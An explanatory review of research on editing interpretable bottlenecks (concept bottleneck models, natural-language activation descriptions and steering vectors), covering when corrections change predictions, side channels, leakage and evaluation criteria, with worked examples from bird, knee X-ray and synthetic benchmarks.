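# Does editing an interpretable bottleneck reliably change what a model does?

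## What an interpretable bottleneck is and what a successful edit must show

An interpretable bottleneck is a stage in a machine-learning model, or in a translator attached to one, whose contents a person can read and change. The contents may be scores for named concepts, such as 0.9 for "bone spur" in a model that grades knee X-rays, or a few paragraphs of English. A radiologist who sees a mistaken score can correct it, hoping for a more accurate grade. A safety tester can delete a statement from a description of a model's internal state and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Both rely on the rest of the model to compute with the edited contents, which it might not do even if the contents are easy to read.

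Most neural networks have no stage that a person can read. A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers, called an activation, from the list before it. A language model handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token position has its own activation at every layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a short explainer from Anthropic, describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. Most editing methods treat an activation as a vector, an arrow with a length and a direction in a space of perhaps several thousand dimensions.

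In transformers, the design behind today's language models, each layer takes its input from a running sum and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. It consists of the token's initial vector plus the output of every layer so far. A vector that a researcher adds halfway through becomes another term in the sum and stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do cancel earlier terms, so an edit can be made correctly and still disappear a few layers later.

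### Built-in bottlenecks and attached translators

An encoder converts an input into a code, and a decoder converts the code back into the input or into something else. An interpretable bottleneck is a code that people can read. The effect of editing it depends on where the code is located.

In a built-in bottleneck, the model computes its prediction from the readable stage. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues write this as ŷ = f(g(x)) in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). For the knee model, x is the X-ray, g is the encoder that turns it into a list of concept scores ĉ, and f computes the severity grade ŷ from those scores. The image affects the prediction only through ĉ. To make an edit, a person overwrites a score and runs f again. The score needs no conversion because f already takes it as input.

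A model that looks similar but lacks this property is easy to build. Koh and colleagues describe a multi-task model that predicts the concepts and the grade separately, both from the same image (c ← x → y in their notation). Its concept scores may be excellent, but changing one doesn't affect the grade, because the model doesn't use the scores to compute it.

An attached translator is added to a model that can run without it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of language models to serve as one. The verbalizer (the encoder) turns an activation h into a text description, and the reconstructor (the decoder) produces an approximation of h from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for making that approximation close to h. This goal doesn't require the text to be accurate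 or even readable. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both models off on ordinary summaries and penalise drift.

The language model under study never receives the description, so rewriting the description has no effect on it until someone converts the change back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this by running the reconstructor twice, on the original text and on the rewritten text, and subtracting the first result from the second. They add the difference, Δ, to the activation the model really had:

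h' = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

‖h‖ is the length of h, and α sets the size of the addition relative to that length. Adding a difference preserves whatever the description missed, whereas swapping in the reconstruction would discard it. A sparse autoencoder is also an attached translator. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions that researchers label afterwards, and an edit to one of its features must also be turned into a change to h.

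The effect of editing a built-in bottleneck depends on how f uses the edited score and whether the input can reach the prediction another way. An edit through an attached translator works only if the description matches something in h, the reconstructor turns the rewritten words into a suitable direction, the strength is right, and the later layers respond. A failed edit to a description may therefore mean that the model does not use the information, or only that the translation went wrong.

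### Setting a value and observing it

An edit, or intervention, sets a value inside the model while the input stays the same. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes the model's value for a concept, not the concept in the world. In their example, swelling in a knee predicts the arthritis grade but does not cause arthritis. Correcting the model's mistaken value for swelling can still improve its prediction, even though draining the knee would not change the disease.

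Changing the input also differs from editing a concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which is about benchmarks for concept models, describes a model that wrongly detects dots in an image of unmarked skin. A user might change the predicted concept from 1 to 0 and pass that value on, or might alter the image. An altered image goes through the whole model again and may change many internal values together, so only correcting the concept shows what that one value does.

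Observing that a concept and a prediction occur together does not show that the concept causes the prediction. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, give the example of a bird classifier whose "has red plumage" concept activates for every picture of a cardinal, although the prediction depends on "has crest". Anyone who observed only the red-plumage concept and the prediction would conclude that red plumage drives the prediction. The paper defines a concept's effect as the change in output when its representation changes and the other concepts keep their values.

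A small calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Let a model answer yes when its score reaches 4, and let the score be

2c + 3r

where c is a readable concept, 0 or 1, and r is a second signal, also 0 or 1, that the model computes from the input and that nobody can read. Suppose r nearly always agrees with c. In a hundred ordinary inputs the four combinations might occur like this:

| c | r | Inputs | Score | Decision |
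|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 5 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 58 | 0 | no |

The decision matches c on 99 of the 100 inputs. If we change c from 0 to 1 on an input from the bottom row, r stays at 0, so the score rises to 2 and the decision is still no. Of the 59 inputs where c was 0, the edit changes the decision on only the one where r was already 1.

Removing c, by contrast, flips the decision on all 40 inputs with a yes, because setting c to 0 lowers the score from 5 to 3. A tester who tried only removals would report a perfect result, even though insertions alone would make c look almost useless. The model needs both signals to reach 4, which can't be seen from the correlation.

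The signal r is a side channel, a route from input to prediction that does not pass through the readable concepts. Designers often add one deliberately, because a list of concepts rarely contains everything a task needs. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe such models as three functions. One predicts the concepts from the input, another predicts the side channel from the input, and the third computes the answer from both. In the extreme case, the side channel already encodes the answer, and the concepts are not needed to compute it. This can happen even when the third function is a simple weighted sum that anyone could inspect, as it is here.

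Debot and Marra measure the dependence by cutting the side channel's link to the input and counting how often the prediction survives. In the example, r is 1 on 41 inputs in a hundred, so cutting the link means giving it that same 41% chance of being 1 whatever the input. With c at 0 the model can never reach 4. With c at 1 it does so 41% of the time, which becomes a no if the cut-off is one half. The model then answers no to everything and agrees with its normal self on 60 inputs of 100, a much less flattering figure than 99. (Concept scores can also smuggle in information about the answer beyond their stated meaning, a problem called leakage, in which case even a model with no separate side channel can mislead its editor.)

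### Steering vectors and the size of an edit

For activations, most edits have the same form:

h' = h + αv

A researcher can steer a model by adding a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation h, which gives h' = h + αv. The steering vector v is a direction meant to change behaviour in a particular way. One common way to compute v is to take the average activation on texts that have some property and subtract the average on texts that lack it. Another is to edit the description, as in the previous formula, and use Δ as the direction.

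Values of α from different papers are hard to compare because each paper scales v differently. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives v a length of 1 and uses the edit h + αmv, where m is the median length of activations at that layer, so an α of 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation. If v is at right angles to an h of that length, the result points 45 degrees away from h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale v to the length of the activation they are editing, which has nearly the same effect. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) define one of their edits by the unscaled difference between two class averages, so an α of 1 moves the activation by that difference, which may be a far smaller step.

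The size of an edit matters because a large one can be off-distribution, meaning that it puts the model, or the decoder that reads the edit, in a state unlike those it met in training or normal use. For instance, the state may lie outside the activation manifold, the region that natural activations occupy. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls the change "harmless" if it falls in directions that make no difference to later layers, and "pernicious" if it sets off computation that ordinary inputs never trigger.

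### What a reliable edit has to pass

A changed output is weak evidence. Five questions apply to any edit, whether to a concept score, a feature or a paragraph of text.

1. Does the output move in the stated direction? The researcher has to fix the direction in advance, and also the measure. In the example above, inserting c raises the score by 2 and almost never changes the decision, so the answer depends on which of the two one reports.

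2. Does it move more than under a random edit of equal size? A large push can disturb a network whatever its direction. For an activation, the comparison is a random vector of the same length. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, also compare against steering vectors built for a different task, which is a harder standard because those vectors come from the model's real activations. For concept scores, the natural counterpart is to change some other concept by the same amount.

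3. Does the edit leave unrelated behaviour alone? *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that researchers usually look for side effects only after steering, on a few measures they picked by hand. Benchmarks have gaps too. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), each existing one covers only part of the ground, and a large one, AxBench, checks for off-target damage only in fluency and instruction-following.

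4. Does it work on new inputs? Researchers commonly find the layer and the strength by trial. If they then report results on the inputs they tuned on, they are reporting the best of many attempts.

5. Do later steps use the new value according to its stated meaning? An edit that passes this test propagates.

The last question is the hardest, and researchers cannot answer it from the output alone. Shih and colleagues distinguish three claims by the test each one needs. An edit at the very end of the network can show a direct effect on the answer. If an earlier edit changes behaviour, later computation responds to it in some way. To show that the model uses the edited value as part of its working state, a researcher has to write in a new value, vary the next operation, and check that the result changes to match.

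Suppose a model keeps a running total, currently 3, and an edit is meant to change it to 10. If the next instruction is "add 2", the model should now output 12. But it could also output 12 by luck, or because the edit simply made "12" more likely. So the researcher repeats the same edit with the instruction "double it". The model will output 20 if it computes from the new total, but still 12 if the edit only favours that answer. Where f is a single weighted sum, such as 2c + 3r, there are no later steps to examine, so the researcher checks whether the weight on the concept suits its meaning and is large enough to matter beside everything else.

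Liu and Chen are concerned with edits that produce the expected output through computation that does not occur when the model reaches that output naturally. How much this matters depends on what the edit is for, much as Grant and colleagues argue that harm depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. Someone who only needs a model to stop producing a certain kind of text may accept such computation if the side effects are tolerable and the edit keeps working on new inputs. But it is a serious problem for someone who edits a model to learn how it would behave in a different situation, because the edited model may be doing something it would never do in that situation.

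## Correcting concepts in bird and knee X-ray classifiers

Research on correcting a model's concepts largely starts with Koh and colleagues. Systems from around 2009 had already recognised faces and animals by first predicting named attributes, but end-to-end neural networks, which go straight from image to answer, soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues brought attribute prediction back into modern networks and studied what happens to the answer when a person corrects the predicted attributes.

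Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary image classifier into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers to hold one number per concept and training those numbers to match human labels. The layers up to that point become the concept predictor g, and the rest become f. Every training image needs labels for both the concepts and the answer, but new images don't need any labels.

### Three ways to train the two stages

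In the independent regime, f learns from the true concept labels and receives g's predictions only once both are finished. In the sequential regime, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. The joint regime trains both at once by minimising, over all training images,

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term penalises a wrong answer, the second penalises a wrong value for each concept cⱼ, and λ sets the weight of the second term. When λ = 0, the second term disappears and the model is trained as an ordinary classifier. A very large λ amounts to the sequential regime.

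Koh and colleagues tried all three on two datasets. The first has 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The model grades arthritis from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had rated, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second, known as CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Crowdworkers' labels for the birds were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. For example, if most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. f is a small three-layer network for the knees and a single weighted sum per species for the birds.

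| Training | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays. It did on the birds, but joint training recovered most of the loss because it lets g adjust its scores to suit f, and so lets g encode extra information in them. All three training regimes predicted the concepts well, with about 3% of bird attributes wrong.

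### Correcting a concept at test time

For a knee X-ray, the radiologist's rating replaces the predicted one. Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist with the dataset's labels. They corrected concepts in the fixed order that had worked best on separate validation images. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Correcting concepts is harder for birds because of the form in which f receives them. In the independent regime, f learned from zeros and ones, so a user can write in a 0 or a 1. In the sequential and joint regimes, f reads logits, which are raw scores that can take any value. The formula σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) turns them into probabilities, but no finite logit gives a probability of exactly 1, so somebody has to choose a number to represent "yes". Koh and colleagues use the 95th percentile of the model's logits for that concept across the training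 images if the concept is present, and the 5th percentile if it is absent.

Koh and colleagues call this rule ad hoc, and it looks weakest for rare attributes. They kept any attribute that occurs in at least 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photos. For the rarest attributes, the 95th percentile lies near the border between photos that show the attribute and photos that don't, so the score used for "yes" may only weakly indicate the attribute. When they gave f probabilities instead of logits, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

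Correcting wing colour sets every attribute in that group (red wing, black wing and so on) at once. Even so, when groups were corrected in random order, the bird models needed several corrections before their accuracy rose much.

The independent models responded best to corrections on both datasets, although before any correction they had the highest error on the knees and nearly the highest on the birds. Both results follow from how f was trained. An independent f is trained on true concept values, which are what a correction supplies, but before correction its inputs are g's predictions, which it was not trained on. A sequential or joint f is trained on g's predictions and may have adapted to their typical errors, so a vector of true values is unlike its training inputs.

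Two further knee experiments show that the usual accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well corrections work. With λ at 0.01, the joint model's concepts drifted from their labels, and correcting them to the true values slightly increased the error. Replacing the three-layer f with a single weighted sum also made corrections less effective, although the two versions had similar concept and grade accuracy before any corrections. Koh and colleagues could not explain the second result.

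### Why one correction often changes little

The bird model in Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, needed about 13 corrections per photo to go from 68% to 90% accuracy. Part of the reason is arithmetic. When f is a weighted sum, correcting concept j from ℓⱼ to ℓ′ⱼ changes the score of species s by

w_sj (ℓ′ⱼ − ℓⱼ)

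where w_sj is the weight of that concept for that species. The prediction switches from a wrong species to the right one only if this change favours the right one by more than its current deficit. One attribute out of 112 seldom carries that much weight.

The concepts are also correlated, and so are the model's mistakes about them. For one bird, Singhi and colleagues list the ten attributes with the largest errors, which include black belly, black breast, grey belly, grey breast and grey underparts. These five errors are nearly the same mistake. If a user corrects only the belly attributes, the breast and underparts attributes keep their old values and still count toward the wrong species.

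A correction can also produce a combination of attributes that was absent from f's training data. After the majority vote, all photos of a species share one list of attributes, so an independent f is trained on at most 200 different lists out of 2¹¹² possible ones. A bird with a corrected black belly and an uncorrected grey breast may match none of them. Training also doesn't require f to learn the separate effect of the belly. If belly and breast always agree, f can divide the weight between them in any proportion, and correcting the belly changes the output only in proportion to the belly's share of that weight.

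### Updating the related concepts

Singhi and colleagues' remedy is a realignment module, a small network between the user and f. It takes the partly corrected list of concepts and outputs new values for the concepts the user has not set, leaving the user's own values unchanged. To train it, they freeze the original model, simulate a sequence of corrections on each training image, and penalise the module at every step for the distance between its updated concepts and the true ones. The updated list also determines which concept the user should check next.

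With realignment, the model reached its ceiling of 93.9% accuracy on CUB after about 16 corrections, compared with 24 without it. On AwA2, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes, it reached 98% after 12 corrections instead of 19. In two of the paper's examples, the model still mistook a groove-billed ani for a raven and a crested auklet for a parakeet auklet after one correction, with or without realignment. After four, the realigned model had both right, while the original model called the ani a red-winged blackbird. Realignment could not help much on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with only eight usable concepts, which were rather noisy. Accuracy stayed below 38% even with every concept corrected.

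A second remedy builds the correlations into the model. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) describe a user who sets a yellow warbler's main colour to yellow. An ordinary concept bottleneck model changes only that value, while a stochastic one also raises the probability of a yellow crown.

It can do so because g predicts more than one logit per concept. For each image it outputs a mean logit μ for every concept and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the concepts' logits vary together. Once a user fixes the logits of a set S of concepts at η′, the standard formula for a multivariate normal distribution gives new means for the rest, R:

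μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′ − μ_S)

The last bracket is how far the user moved the corrected concepts, and the covariances determine how much of that shift carries over to each of the other concepts.

The percentile rule can move a logit in the wrong direction. Suppose the model gives a present concept a logit of 3, and the 95th percentile is 2. Confirming the concept would lower its logit, and the logits of all positively related concepts would fall too. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore move the logit in the direction of the correction, as far as the edge of a 99% confidence region around the prediction. For a single concept, that is a move of 2.58 standard deviations.

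In an invented example, the logits for "yellow body" and "yellow crown" have means of −1 and −0.5, variances of 1, and a covariance of 0.8. When a user confirms the yellow body, its logit rises by 2.58. The crown's logit therefore rises by 0.8 × 2.58, to about 1.56, and the probability of a yellow crown goes from 38% to 83% even though the user hasn't checked the crown. The label predictor then receives a 1 for the body and sampled values of 0 or 1 for the crown.

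Before any corrections, the stochastic model classified 69.9% of the CUB birds correctly, compared with 67.7% for an ordinary model that also passes zeros and ones to f. Its accuracy also rose faster than the ordinary model's with each correction, and this advantage was most useful over the first few. An earlier design, which predicts concepts in sequence so that each can depend on earlier ones, took 15 times as long to run as the stochastic model. It matched or beat the stochastic model only when users had corrected nearly all the concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute that late advantage to the earlier design's independently trained f, which is consistent with what Koh and colleagues had found.

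Retraining a whole model to gain this ability takes a long time. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) freeze an existing model and train only an added module that predicts the covariances. On CUB this took 740 seconds, against 8,134 for a stochastic model trained from scratch. Accuracy averaged over the sequence of corrections, from none to all, rose from 95.5% for the ordinary model to 96.8%, about the same as for the fully retrained one. Over the first few corrections, though, the retrained model was still more accurate. Including corrections in training raised the average to 97.0% but took 14,084 seconds, longer than training a stochastic model from scratch. They tested the method only on CUB. Switching the module off restores the original model's predictions exactly, which could matter for a medical model that a regulator has already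 approved.

All of this assumes that the concepts are good enough to predict the answer. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cut the CUB list from 112 concepts to 22, and the stochastic model's accuracy fell to 49.0%. They then added a side channel of 20 unlabelled variables and included them in the same covariance matrix as the concepts, so that correcting a concept also updates them. Accuracy before corrections returned to 68.2%, and it passed 90% once all 22 concepts were corrected.

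The effect of correcting concepts depended heavily on the training objective. Marcou and colleagues include a term that penalises wrong answers after all the concepts have been corrected. When they left it out and widened the side channel to 500 variables, correcting concepts barely changed the accuracy, even though the model predicted the concepts about as well as before. With the term, the wide model responded to corrections as strongly as the narrow one.

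These repairs suit someone who wants the right answer from few corrections. They are less suitable for finding out what one concept does, because a single edit now changes many values, while Rountree and colleagues' definition of a concept's effect requires the other concepts to stay fixed. The updates are also guesses based on typical cases, and they can be wrong. On AwA2, Marcou and colleagues found that the first few corrections made the concept predictions slightly worse overall before further corrections improved them.

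### Choosing which concept to correct

Corrections mainly take up an expert's time, so the order in which concepts are corrected matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules for choosing which concept to correct next. The simplest picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. With this rule, a user had to correct 12 individual attributes to halve the error on CUB, compared with 43 when picking at random. The advantage was smaller for users who corrected whole groups of attributes, who had to correct 7 of the 28 groups with the rule and 11 at random.

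Another rule tries each concept at 0 and at 1, measures how far the prediction moves, and weights the two results by how probable each value is. Unlike a rule based on uncertainty alone, it takes into account whether f gives the concept any weight. For k concepts it needs 2k + 2 runs of f, which take little time compared with an expert's work. It did best on SkinCon, a set of skin images, though by a smaller margin.

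Concepts also differ in who can check them. In the chest X-rays used in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), a layperson can recognise some concepts, such as a fracture. Others, such as an enlarged heart, need a nurse or physician, and some can be labelled only by a radiologist. A rule that treats every correction as equally expensive may send easy questions to the wrong person.

Shin and colleagues also found a problem with the common practice of setting an attribute to 0 when the photo doesn't show it, which Koh and colleagues describe doing for the birds in their appendix. A black tern still has black wings when they are out of view, so the 0 is wrong. On photos where the model already had every concept right, corrections should have changed nothing, but this practice raised the error to more than seven times its starting level.

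The majority vote also causes a problem with atypical birds. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that the model tended to identify the birds with white underparts correctly only when it wrongly predicted black underparts, so correcting that prediction could make it misidentify the bird. Corrections on CUB therefore succeed partly because the labels describe the species rather than the bird in the photo.

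### Intervenability, and training for it

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned responsiveness to corrections into a single number, which they call intervenability:

E[ L(ŷ, y) − L(ŷ′, y) ]

ŷ is the prediction before the edit, ŷ′ is the prediction after it, and L is the loss, a penalty for being wrong. The average is taken over inputs and over edits, with a chosen rule for picking and setting the concepts. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, a correction that raises this probability from 50% to 80% scores 0.69 − 0.22 = 0.47. A negative average means that corrections make predictions worse on average. The result depends on the rule, so two models can be compared only under the same one.

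The measure also applies to networks without a concept layer. Laguna and colleagues train a probe, a small model that predicts the concepts from an activation z, on a modest set of labelled images. To make an edit, they search for a new activation z′ that minimises

λ L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

where q is the probe, c′ the values the user wants, and d the distance between the old and new activations. A large λ enforces the user's values, and a small one keeps z′ close to the original. The later layers then run on z′. If the probe is linear and covers one concept, the search can only move z along the probe's own direction, so the edit is a steering vector with an automatically chosen strength.

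They then fine-tune the later layers to give the right answer from z′, which amounts to training for intervenability. In their main test, on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, corrections did not help ordinary networks. After fine-tuning, corrections helped these networks more than they helped a concept bottleneck model. Even without corrections, the fine-tuned network ranked an abnormal X-ray above a normal one 80.8% of the time, compared with 78.9% before fine-tuning and 76.5% for the bottleneck model. Models given a concept layer after training gained nothing from corrections or got worse.

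However, fine-tuning changes the network, so the tuned version may respond to "fracture" even if the original did not rely on fractures. This makes the method better for building a correctable model than for investigating an existing one. High intervenability also does not guarantee that f uses each concept sensibly, because it measures only whether answers improve on average.

### Corrections under controlled conditions

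When corrections fail on the bird and X-ray tasks, nobody can be sure whether the cause is the model, the labels or the list of concepts. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using artificial tasks whose true rule is known. In one, a model sorts pictures of robots into two fictional types according to their body parts. An ordinary image network classifies 88% of the pictures correctly.

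The benchmark compares the plain concept bottleneck model with three later designs. A concept embedding model represents each concept as a vector instead of a single number, a probabilistic model treats each concept as a distribution over vectors, and an energy-based model learns concepts and answers together. All three let information beyond the listed concepts reach the answer. The benchmark tests each model with the seven concepts in the true rule and with twelve that annotators would plausibly have listed after seeing a limited sample of robots. The figures are percentages of robots classified correctly when every correction is right.

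| Design | True concepts: none corrected | Up to one | All | Annotators' concepts: none corrected | Up to one | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 84.5 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 77.6 | 83.5 | 85.7 |
| Concept embedding | 84.2 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 87.6 |
| Probabilistic | 86.8 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 84.7 | 86.1 |
| Energy-based | 87.3 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 84.3 |

Given the true concepts, the oldest and simplest design improved the most, and nearly all of its gain came from the first correction. The main cause is the knees, a body part that affects the answer but that the model detects no better than chance. When the researchers forced the weight on knees to zero, the gain from correcting every concept fell from about 8 percentage points to 1 or 2. Correcting a concept helps most when f relies on it but g cannot detect it.

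With the annotators' list, no design beat the ordinary network, even when every concept was corrected. The list named six types of foot, and 40% of the test robots had other types. For those robots, all the foot concepts were correctly false, so they gave f no information about whether the feet were pointed or flat, which it needed. The plain model got 77% of these robots right and 92% of the others. The extra information in the newer designs did not make up for this. The concept embedding model encoded the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that a predictor trained on the familiar ones could not use.

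In the probabilistic model, a correction replaces the vector computed from the image with a learned "present" or "absent" vector. If the model can't detect the concept, those two vectors are almost identical, so the correction discards information from the image and puts almost nothing in its place.

Real correctors make mistakes, and the pattern of those mistakes matters more than their number. A simulated expert and a language model each judged about 80% of the robots' concepts correctly. The expert's corrections gave the plain model 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, but the language model's corrections gave it only 11%, because their errors were concentrated on the knees. When a language model also chose the concepts, even perfect corrections made the plain model less accurate, because it had come to depend on information hidden in its soft scores.

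In a second task, models classify completed Sudoku boards as valid or invalid. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block is valid, and a board is valid only if all of them are. The model can pass boards to a human but must be right on 99% of those it decides. The plain concept model decided 80% of the boards unaided, while an ordinary network decided under 3%. Letting a human verify up to three concepts on each undecided board raised the plain model's share to 84%, and verifying all 27 raised it to 89%, but the standard errors are about 6 points, so these gains are uncertain. For every design except the concept embedding model, between 38% and 49% of the undecided boards remained undecided even after a human verified every concept. Most of these were invalid boards that broke only a few rules. Their concepts were all correct by then, but f had not learned firmly enough that a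 single broken rule makes a board invalid.

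## Information hidden in concept scores and corrections that backfire

A person reads a score of 0.63 for "fur" as moderate confidence that an animal has fur. The label predictor f receives the score as a number and can use any pattern in it, including patterns unrelated to fur. When a score has this kind of leakage, correcting it removes the hidden information along with the mistake, so an accurate correction can make the model's prediction worse.

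### Telling cats from dogs by fur and tail

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, imagine an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept values don't distinguish them. But the concept predictor g can give fur a slightly higher probability than tail when the photo shows a cat, and a slightly lower one when it shows a dog. The label predictor f can then tell cats from dogs by comparing the two probabilities.

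Here is the example with invented scores. Let f compute 50 × (fur − tail) and turn the result into a probability of "cat" with the σ formula:

| Photo | Fur | Tail | Result | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, nothing corrected | 0.69 | 0.63 | 3 | 95% |
| Dog, nothing corrected | 0.63 | 0.69 | −3 | 5% |
| Dog, fur corrected to 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 15.5 | over 99.9% |
| Dog, both corrected to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

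The dog does have fur, so changing its fur score from 0.63 to 1 is right. But the edit turns the model's correct answer into a wrong one, given with near certainty, because f treats a high fur score as a sign of a cat. Correcting the tail score as well removes the remaining signal and leaves f at chance. If a user corrects fur on equal numbers of cats and dogs, the model calls them all cats, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50% even though every edit is correct.

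Joint training encourages this code because it lowers the label loss much more than it raises the concept loss. Suppose the photos are blurry and g would otherwise give both concepts 0.66. Moving the scores to 0.63 and 0.69 raises the concept loss by only 0.002 per photo but lowers the label loss from 0.69 to 0.05. The weight λ on the concept loss would have to exceed 300 before the code increased the total loss.

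Havasi and colleagues compared "soft" models, which pass probabilities to f, with "hard" ones, which pass only zeros and ones. On CUB, a soft model trained jointly with a small λ of 0.01 predicted the right species for 82.1% of the birds but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1%. A hard model predicted the right species for 79.5% and got all the concepts right for 68.0%. Supplying true concepts improved the hard models but quickly made the soft models from sequential and joint training worse, and these soft models still made mistakes after every concept had its true value.

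Corrections can also help soft joint models. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained one on the same bird data with the concept-loss weight, λ, set to 10. Correcting all the concepts raised its accuracy from 71.0% to 98.0%. Koh and colleagues had also found that corrections helped their joint bird models. The choice of λ probably explains part of the disagreement, but the experiments differ in other ways.

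Because g normally predicts each concept separately, it can produce impossible combinations such as fur with scales. If it passes only zeros and ones, f can no longer use the probabilities to make up for them. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, each from the image and the concepts before it. Their model predicted the species correctly for 81.7% of the birds, close to the best soft model, and the full list of concepts correctly for 81.4%. Vandenhirtz and colleagues later compared their own stochastic model with this design.

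### Leakage without joint training

Concept scores can leak information about a task's answer even if g finishes training before anyone chooses the task, and so is never rewarded for encoding that answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained g to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Then they froze g and trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. Both concepts were false for every image, so f should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

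This happens because g's probability for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from g's boundary between fours and everything else. Even when g rates every image as probably not a 4, the differences between the probabilities show roughly where each image lies among the others. The "is a 4" scores correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

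This affects how people should interpret a trained model. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a predicted score for "increased tremors" can help a model diagnose Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease don't go together in the data. The score may be useful because of other information it contains.

Leakage gets worse when the list lacks a concept that the task needs. In another of their experiments, the answer is yes if at least two of three independent concepts are true, but the model has labels and units for only two. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, while the jointly trained concept model reached 0.999. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing.) Each of the concept model's two scores also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled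 unit did not fix this, because the unit didn't reliably represent the missing concept and the labelled scores stayed impure.

Rounding the scores would destroy the code in the cat-and-dog example, since all four scores round to 1. But rounding doesn't always remove hidden information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture more about an image than one might expect.

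### Measuring leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts alone. Any surplus must come from information beyond the true concepts. The measure is easy to understand, but it can't detect leakage when the true concepts are enough for perfect accuracy, because then no surplus is possible.

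Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the information itself. Their method uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y, which is 1 bit if cats and dogs are equally common. The mutual information I(a, y) is the amount by which knowing a reduces that uncertainty. The concepts-task leakage of concept i is

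max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the predicted score and cᵢ the true value. In the cat-and-dog example, the true value of "fur" is always 1 and tells nothing about the animal, so the second term is 0. The predicted score is 0.69 for every cat and 0.63 for every dog and so identifies the animal completely, which makes the first term 1. The leakage is therefore 1, the highest possible value.

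Interconcept leakage measures what one concept's score reveals about another concept's score, beyond what their true values reveal about each other:

max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The subtraction matters because some concepts really are related. A tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) is correlated with its stage (how far the cancer has spread), but doctors assess the two separately, so a grade score that also encodes stage could mislead them.

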